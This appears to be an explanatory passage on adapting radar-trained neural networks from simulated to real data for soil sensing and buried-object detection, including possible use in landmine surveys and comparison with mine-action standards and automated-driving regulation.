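Simulated data is easier to label, because the simulation records where each object is, but simulated radar differs from real radar. Wang, Aziz and Alipour (2025), in *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing*, trained networks to estimate soil properties using labeled simulated signals and unlabeled real ones. One part of the network classified signals as simulated or real, while the other learned features that made this difficult. The most successful versions either also reconstructed the radar signal from those features, to preserve the physical information, or estimated the soil properties one after another.

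The method was tested for 11 days in a yard at the University of Illinois, where rain raised the soil's permittivity from 3.9 to 14.3. With training on simulated data alone, the correlation between estimated and measured permittivity was 0.892. The best of the adapted networks reached 0.987. A layer of leaves on the soil lowered these correlations to 0.613 and 0.835, respectively.

The researchers first had to calibrate the simulator to match the radar. Without this calibration, every method was less accurate. The best correlation was still 0.945, but that network's estimates were off by almost 10 on average, enough to make dry soil look soaked. The yard also had a metal plate about 10 cm down to strengthen the echo. The study shows that adaptation can improve soil readings, but the researchers did not test whether a network could find a buried object.

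Wang and Sun (2026), in *FFDT*, convert simulated signals into those that a particular radar would record. They measure the real radar's response to a large metal plate at several distances and angles, and do the same for the simulated radar. For each simulated echo, they work out the angle at which it arrives, remove the simulated radar's response at that angle and apply the real radar's. Each radar needs this calibration only once.

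In one test, they trained a detector to find cavities, manholes and pipelines under roads:

| Training data | mAP@50 | mAP with 70% overlap | mAP with 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0.900 | 0.768 | 0.183 |
| Converted simulation | 0.994 | 0.879 | 0.590 |

The "real" radar in this test was a more detailed simulation, and the test set had only 45 recordings. Wang and Sun also used two physical radars to record a metal rod in air. Conversion cut the largest error from about 100% of the peak signal to 9% for their own radar, and to 15% for a commercial one. Training on converted data also helped a network remove clutter from recordings made in a box of dry sand while keeping the rod's echo, but Wang and Sun did not report a detection rate.

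The conversion corrects for the radar but not for unknown soil. For a new site, Wang and Sun suggest simulating many soils across the plausible range of permittivity. A team could run these simulations before it arrives, but it would still need planted targets to check the range. No one has published either method's recall for buried mines in the field.

The remaining options are to leave the detector out or to use only its alarms, as in a first survey of whether an area is mined. International mine-action standards, as Dulce Rubio and colleagues describe them, require a comprehensive inspection of suspected areas before anyone declares them safe. A learned detector can help a team decide where to begin, but a map without alarms from an untested detector doesn't meet that requirement.

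Road rules put more of the burden on the system itself. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to declare the conditions in which the system can operate. The car must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and ask the driver to take over. A mine detector has no driver, so its team would have to write down in advance which failed check stops the survey and who searches the ground instead.
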